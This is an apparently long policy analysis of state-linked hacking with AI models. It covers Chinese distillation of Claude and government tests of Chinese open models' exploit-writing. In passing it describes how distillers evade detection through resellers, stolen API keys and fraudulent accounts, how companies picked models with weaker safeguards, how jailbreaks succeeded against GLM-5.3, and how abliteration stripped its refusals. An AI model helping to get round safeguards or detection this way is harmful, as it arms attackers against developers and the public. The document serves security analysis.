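The mention of AI in the coverage came from a separate American warning. On 19 August five US agencies announced that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. The Next Web and others reported this alongside the British attack, so readers could easily connect the two. The agencies did not identify the hackers. They described "reconnaissance and capability development", which means finding exposed controllers and preparing to attack them (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They also said AI had dramatically cut the expertise and time needed to write working exploits for these devices (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US warns Siemens devices can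 be hacked*).

There is some circumstantial evidence of Iranian involvement in the American activity. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint government advisory published in April, described Iranian-affiliated hackers attacking industrial controllers. The agencies added Siemens equipment to the advisory on 22 July. Four days later, a wave of attacks on water systems began in Minnesota and spread to about a dozen states. Some caused flooding or left taps without pressure. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber analyst, thought the AI-assisted activity looked like a continuation of the same campaign.

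News reports differ on whether the US government has blamed Iran for the water attacks. Khaleej Times reported on 19 August that federal officials had not formally linked the attacks to Iran, and that President Trump had said he did not believe Iran was involved. A few days later The Next Web, citing CNBC, reported that three federal agencies had blamed Iran.

AI makes it even harder to tell who carried out an attack. Anthropic warns investigators that an attack's sophistication is now weak evidence of who was behind it, since a lone hacker with a good model can do work that used to need a state's resources. For example, a capable foreign service could attack poorly protected industrial controllers, but so could a much weaker group with some help from a model.

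### What Iran can draw on

Building a frontier hacking system is the least realistic of the five ways for Iran to obtain one. According to The Next Web, the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that Tehran spends tens of millions of dollars on hacking groups with hundreds of members each. Training a frontier model costs far more. American sanctions also forbid the sale of advanced chips to Iran, and the country has been at war with the United States and Israel since February 2026.

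The war makes it hard to measure how much AI has helped Iran's hackers. Israel's national cyber chief said in June that Iranian attacks on the country had tripled within a year. Iran had strong reasons to attack more often anyway, so the increase is not evidence that AI made its hackers more productive.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Iran or Russia, yet the cases above show hackers from both countries using their models or Google's. Anthropic has seen people running influence operations hide their location with private networks, foreign phone numbers and intermediary services. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and blended the traffic in with that of the keys' owners. A hacker with a stolen key does not have to pay, and the developer's records show an ordinary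 customer. These methods would work equally well from Iran.

Open-weight models avoid the account problem. Iran would have to find chips to run the larger ones, but an Iranian group could run a model the size of the one LAMEHUG used on a single good server.

### Access or ownership

LBC quotes Feike Hacquebord, principal threat researcher at TrendAI, as saying, "What matters is access." Hacquebord concludes from cases like these that hostile states can benefit from powerful AI without building or owning it.

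The GTG-20006 case supports this. The group ran an intelligence operation against governments on several continents without training a model or buying chips, and AI did most of the work. For a country short of chips, an account with an AI developer has an advantage over a copy of the model's weights, because the model runs on the developer's chips.

The strongest objection is that Hacquebord's word "access" is ambiguous. As far as Anthropic could tell, none of the hackers it caught had used its strongest models. GTG-20006 is therefore evidence that a state can do a great deal of damage with ordinary models, but not that Russia can get access to the best ones.

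The difference matters because the two kinds of model are useful for different things. Anthropic notes that none of the operations it investigated depended on an entirely new technique. They relied on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched equipment, and AI made this work faster and cheaper. Hacquebord is right about this familiar kind of espionage. Hackers would need access to Mythos-class models to find and exploit zero-days as those models do, and no Russian or Iranian group is known to have had it.

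Either kind of access also carries the risk that a foreign company will read the hackers' work and expose it, which an intelligence service avoids by running its own model. When Anthropic caught GTG-20006, it banned the accounts, published the names of the group's malware, described its targets and methods, and shared what it had learned with governments and other companies. It is unclear how much this slowed the Russians. Microsoft dates the hotel group's AI-supported operations to February 2026 and still called its intrusions ongoing on 31 July, but did not say which models the hackers used. Anthropic has not said when it cut GTG-20006 off.

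A banned hacker can also switch to another AI model. TrendAI describes a hacker who was using an American service to steal passwords and explore a network. When the service became unreliable, the hacker continued with a Chinese model. TrendAI could not identify the group behind the attack, but Russian and Iranian hackers could do the same. They would probably lose some quality with each switch, but that may not matter much for phishing or sorting stolen mail.

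Bans work better when there is no good substitute, and the strongest hacking models have none. In June 2026 the Czech government's cyber agency, NÚKIB, wrote in *Nové AI frontier modely významně navyšují schopnost autonomně detekovat a zneužívat zranitelnosti* (2026) that it was only a matter of time before malicious actors misused such models. Anthropic has already seen groups target AI vendors, evaluators and members of trusted-access programmes in the hope of reaching restricted models, and a Russian-speaking criminal failed in more than a dozen attempts to access an unreleased version of Claude.

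The SVR would be a more serious opponent. Microsoft says that Midnight Blizzard, an SVR hacking group, often targets IT service providers and often gets in through valid accounts. A hacker who took over an account that Anthropic or OpenAI had already approved would have the account holder's permissions, and the developer would have to detect the intruder solely from how the account was used.

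## Chinese companies training on the answers of American models

Since February 2026, Anthropic and the US government have accused Chinese AI companies of using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic can cut off a hacker's access to Claude by closing the account, but a company that has saved Claude's answers can still use them to train a model that no American developer can switch off. The companies mostly wanted to improve their models' coding and reasoning. It is less clear whether the models also become better at hacking as a result.

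### How a weaker model learns from a stronger one

The developer starts by collecting prompts, such as programming tasks, mathematics problems or questions from its own customers. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then trains its weaker model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For a single reply, the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) is

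$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's reply, $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The loss is large when these probabilities are low. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The developer adjusts the weights a little to lower the loss, then repeats this over the whole collection of replies.

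The developer then refines the student model by generating more examples, throwing out the bad ones, and using reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that the copying stage takes roughly a million prompts with good answers and calls it "the start of a long, strenuous process".

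Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In their version, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible answer, which hold more information than the answer alone. A developer can still do this with its own models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that an outsider usually sees only the finished text.

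Distillation is ordinary and often legitimate. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, writes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as a common part of this year's frontier training. American companies object when a competitor does it without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train rivals, so a company that ignores this breaks a contract. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

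A model can learn much more from another model's reasoning than from its answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the output of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Before training, it solved under 1 per cent of school-level word problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised that to 3.4 per cent, while including the larger models' reasoning raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. The reasoning helped far less on harder competition problems, where the score rose from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16. The gains may differ in size for a larger model than Llama-3.2-3B.

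American developers know this and usually show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. In the same experiments, the student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something.

### The accusations

Several American companies had complained about distillation before 2026, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the first detailed figures. It reported that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three targeted Claude's reasoning, and MiniMax and Moonshot also targeted its coding and tool use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.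 When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

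In a memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models and promised to share intelligence with the companies affected (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). He also conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*).

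In a June letter that Reuters obtained, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

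The US government's fullest statement came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the charges against each company. The agencies list which versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok they say each company copied, in some cases as far back as late 2024. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

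The agencies thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers this as an inference, without direct evidence. The advisory doesn't show that a Chinese intelligence service asked for the campaigns.

Anthropic's own report that month covered seven Chinese companies and had by far the largest count. It gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
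|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap. The June letter covers 22 April to 5 June and the September report covers May to July, so 36 days fall in both. Adding the figures to get 180 million would count many exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the true total from 22 April through July is between 151 and 180 million.

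An exchange also doesn't necessarily produce one training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. An agent working on a program sends a new request for each step, so a single task can take many exchanges. If a typical task took 100 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 1.5 million tasks, close to the size of one of the training sets Lambert describes. The 100-step figure is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published the number of tasks.

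The requests forwarded to Anthropic included some from a DeepSeek customer who was an IT operator handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. Those requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Russians who choose a Chinese model to hide their activity from Americans may not always succeed.

### Twenty-six requests a day

The 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges described in the June letter were spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. An office worker who uses Claude regularly could easily send that many, so a developer looking for unusually heavy users would have found nothing unusual about the average account.

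The real daily figure for accounts in use was probably higher, because Anthropic bans accounts and the distillers replace them. If each account lasted only five days, it sent about 230 requests a day, which a programmer using a coding agent might also send.

The September report describes a later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person keeps up that rate, but agents and company software do, so a simple cap on exchanges per account would also restrict many paying customers.

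A developer has to compare accounts to detect this copying. Anthropic looks for similar prompts, sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, that all target one narrow skill. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing exposed DeepSeek's accounts. According to the joint advisory, a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage is also suspicious.

The distillers try to break up these patterns. They get access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open accounts under false identities or use stolen API keys. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for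 what. The distillers also spread their traffic across cloud providers and several American developers, so that no one company sees all of it.

A company can also get Claude's answers without querying Claude directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' questions and the American models' replies. In SenseTime's case, Claude's developer would have to catch the vendors, and by then the transcripts may already be for sale.

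The three agencies recommended that American developers share what they detect and quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers, with no way to know. False alarms seem likely when accounts each send only 26 requests a day.

### The one attempt on Fable

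Almost all of this distillation involved Claude's Opus models, which are a level below Fable and Mythos. Anthropic has not seen any attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Its September report mentions only one distillation case that involved a Fable model, and its purpose was hacking.

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu set out to copy the hacking skills of American frontier models. Its researchers turned public collections of known software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They wanted a strong model to solve the challenges so they could train on its solutions.

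Zhipu first tried Fable, but its hacking safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. It switched to the best model of another American developer, which Anthropic does not name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

The case suggests that safeguards can protect against distillation as well as direct misuse, but that they protect only the developer that has them. This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in saying its product beat a competitor's.

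The US government says Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Kratsios made the accusation in July, when he also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia chips, according to Quartz (2026). The joint advisory repeats the charge about Fable. Anthropic's report describes Moonshot collecting Claude's reasoning but does not mention Moonshot using Fable. Lambert doubts that Fable 5 came out early enough to make a difference to Kimi K3. Anthropic released it in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had six weeks at most. The government may know of traffic through cloud providers or resellers that Anthropic could not trace, but it has not published such evidence. Moonshot denies the charge and credits its own innovations.

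### Whether hacking skill carries over

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* bases its argument on the premise that a model trained on another model's answers can copy only what those answers show. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little exploit writing. A model trained on it could come close to American models in general ability but remain well behind at hacking. Kimi K3 fits this description. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, it did less than half as well as the leading American models at writing exploits (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they measured skills that a distiller would rarely see.

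This is plausible, but the scores don't prove it. Kimi K3 could be weak at writing exploits because Moonshot has less computing power, or because exploit writing is among the last skills a model acquires. The argument also depends on Moonshot having relied heavily on Claude's answers, which Moonshot denies.

Another reason to expect a gap is that Alibaba collected its answers from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test. A model that copied Opus 4.6 perfectly would still be poor at writing exploits, with or without safeguards. Models trained on another model's answers also usually end up somewhat weaker than the original, although later refinement can take them further.

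Anthropic says its research found that training a student model on a frontier model's answers can help it gain dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology, even when those answers contain little about either. The explanation is that the student picks up general reasoning, which helps with almost everything. Carlini and colleagues explained Mythos Preview's hacking skill in much the same way. But Anthropic's report gives no figures for the effect, and the company has campaigned for years for tighter controls on China.

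Independent evidence is limited. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that open-weight models trained on a frontier model's harmless-looking chemistry answers became better at dangerous chemistry, though the same may not be true of hacking. For hacking, in *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on more than 160,000 examples. The models' scores rose by an average of about 24 per cent on CyberGym, a security benchmark, and about 10 per cent on capture-the-flag challenges. But only about a sixth of the examples were ordinary coding and the rest dealt with security or hardware, so the gains don't show what the models would have learned from coding transcripts alone.

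Both sides could be right if hacking is several skills. Ordinary programming transcripts show how to read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake in it, run tools and keep track of a long job, and a model trained on them probably learns these skills. The transcripts rarely show how to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, which is a specialised skill. Most real intrusions don't need a new exploit, so a distilled model could be quite useful to a spy service and still be unable to do what Mythos does.

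Safeguards also would not stop a company from training its model to write exploits without answers from Claude. A computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, so exploit writing is well suited to reinforcement learning. Zhipu's challenges could be used for this training even without a teacher model to solve them. The company would need a great deal of computing power, and skilled people to build the exercises.

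AI companies are finding it hard to keep their models' reasoning hidden. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover Claude's full reasoning from the coded references that its service returns to customers. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI system that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Access to hidden reasoning could make distillation cheaper, because a student model learns most from the reasoning. It would help less with hacking, since a model that refuses to write an exploit produces no reasoning about the finished exploit to recover. Anthropic has since made Claude's reasoning harder to extract, but the distillers will presumably look for another way to get it.

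### What distillation explains about China's progress

In July, when the US government was threatening sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, was the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot. After the joint advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and the six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

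The flat denial is hard to believe, because Chinese researchers have published accounts of training models on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described a similar use of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in April 2025. Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times.

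Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a paper from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered foreign models unsuitable for classified material, so they trained a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks, using summaries of software code written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was an old and weak model by then, and summarising code is a very different task from attacking it. But the paper shows why an intelligence service might want a distilled model even if it is worse than the original, since the service can run it on its own networks.

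People disagree more about how much distillation has helped China progress than about whether it happens. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation helps somewhat but is unlikely to be the primary factor, and she warns against policies that assume Chinese advances rest only on theft. She also points out that distillation can't be used to steal a whole model, which would require a copy of the weights. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

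The American claim is the hardest to support, because testing it would require comparing a model trained with American answers to the same model trained without them, and only the Chinese companies could do that. The number of exchanges shows how much the companies wanted Claude's answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. Still, Alibaba and the others spent many months and a lot of money and effort getting these answers, which would be strange if the benefit were small.

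Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time, because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models may be easier to learn from. A developer that distills from an open-weight model doesn't need fraudulent accounts, and no American company can cut off its access.

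## How far Chinese open models trail on hacking tests

Hackers who download a Chinese open-weight model avoid American oversight but get a weaker model. In the summer of 2026, British and American government testers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, trailed the best American models by several months. But GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, wrote browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

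### The two main tests

ExploitBench, the public Carnegie Mellon University test on which Mythos Preview had stood out, consists of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a copy of V8 that still has the flaw and the patch that later fixed it. For each flaw, it has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can.

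Sixteen flags mark how far the attack gets. The model earns the first flags by making V8 run the faulty code and then crash. It earns later flags by reading and changing memory that should be out of reach, and by redirecting the program to instructions of the attacker's choice. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code inside the program. The score is the percentage of available flags captured, so a model can score fairly well without finishing any exploit.

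The second test, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step cyber range that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. It simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and faces no defenders.

The joint results from UK AISI and CAISI came out in July.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
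| Flaws with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the institutes did not name these American models. They were probably newer than Mythos Preview, which scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in that report and 24 per cent in the joint test, so a difference of a few points between runs means little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far too large to be variation between runs.

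ExploitBench gives the model the patch, so it resembles what happens after a fix is published, when attackers study the fix to learn what it repaired and then attack machines that haven't been updated. It does not test whether a model can find a zero-day.

The steps of The Last Ones take different amounts of work, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that Kimi K3 did half of the attack. In AISI's test on the same range, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until stalling at step 11. AISI could not tell whether models stall because they lack the hacking skill for the next step or because they can't keep a long plan going.

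Kimi K3 finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven of their ten. At those rates an attacker would need about ten tries on average with Kimi K3 and one or two with the best American models. With only ten attempts, however, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

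The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 separately and reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did well on short technical problems and was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. It solved none of the hardest tasks, which involve an open-ended search for flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with basic hacking knowledge than with reliability over a long operation.

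### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines the results of many tests into a single number for each model. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students and also need to know how hard each question was. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

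CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then plots ability in points. A model 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9 per cent chance of success.

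The same 400 points matter much less on easy tasks:

| Stronger model's success rate | Success rate of a model 400 points lower |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

This matters for real hacking because many targets are easy. A weaker model may do nearly as well as the best one at getting past a default password, but it will almost always fail against a well-protected browser.

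GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of the capture-the-flag challenges in CAISI's collection, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. That difference would be about 230 Elo points if all the challenges were equally hard. Their difficulty varies, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

The scale treats hacking as one ability, which CAISI's results show is only roughly true. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the capture-the-flag challenges by 71 per cent to 66, but lost to it on ExploitBench by 41 to 57, so a single score for each model cannot rank the two correctly on both tests. The problem is worst for Kimi K3, which CAISI placed on the scale using ExploitBench alone and therefore gave a wider margin of error. If Kimi K3 is better at other parts of hacking than at writing exploits, the scale understates its overall hacking ability.

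### Four to seven months

AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Tester and test | Chinese model | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
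| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined scale | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The short tasks run from problems for people with some technical background to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience. AISI trusts the short tasks more than the ranges because it has more of them. It repeated the comparison on all 96 of its tasks with 20 times as many tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The lag on short tasks therefore doesn't seem to depend on the original, smaller token limit.

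The headline range of 4 to 7 months leaves out the worst result. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a frontier model for hacking even at its release. The range also describes only the best open model at a given time, and others can be much further behind.

The 2025 figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, but an American test from that year also found a Chinese model trailing. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It solved 40 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. CAISI found it weaker at hacking than GPT-5, then about three months old, and Claude Opus 4, then about six months old.

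Estimates of China's position in AI generally are less precise. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. The hacking tests show a wider gap than Stanford's index suggests for general ability.

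### What a few months amount to

A lag in months says little about ability unless one knows how fast ability is growing. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. A model that is $L$ months behind would therefore handle tasks shorter by a factor of

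$$2^{L/3.6}$$

METR found that the best public models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A lag of 4 months would cut that by a factor of about 2.2, to roughly 12 hours, and a lag of 7 months would cut it by a factor of about 3.9, to roughly 7 hours.

This is only an illustration, because METR measures mostly software tasks and hacking ability may improve faster or slower. But it shows why a shrinking lag can be misleading. If the doubling time had been twice as long in 2025, the old lag of 6 to 10 months would have meant a gap in ability of about 1.8 to 2.6 times. The gap in months could then have shrunk while the gap in ability stayed about the same or grew.

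### GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Four months later, GLM-5.3 repeated it in one respect. Zhipu released the model in August, after a two-week delay for more safety testing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as able to build complete exploits autonomously.

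Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain a difference of six. In July, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 had produced a complete exploit for any of the test's 41 flaws. In an internal Anthropic test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all 100.

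Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model themselves. In one session it found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. In another test, they gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and a second known flaw, and it combined the two into a working exploit. The model ran for eight hours, a person spent 20 minutes on the work, and the total cost was $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

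Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, but other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

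The gap looked bigger on longer operations. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. Another closed model completed 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenario sets differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Astra is also a much newer model than Mythos Preview. The label "Mythos-class" in Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, fits the first Mythos model and the V8 test, but it doesn't imply that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos 5.2.

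Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 relied heavily on memory. In tests of finding flaws in open-source programs, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The rules allowed this, but it is unclear whether the model discovered the flaws or had already learned about them. A hacker could still use a remembered flaw in a popular open-source program, but memory would not help with a company's private software, which the model has never seen.

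GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. Irregular's testers saw no refusals on offensive tasks. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. The researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals (abliteration), and the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

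### Models with the hacking data taken out

Since then, several Chinese companies have said they deliberately limited their newest models' hacking skills. Moonshot AI published the most detail when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning.

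Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as its training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that reinforcement learning on security tasks is fairly close to that. Moonshot then removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

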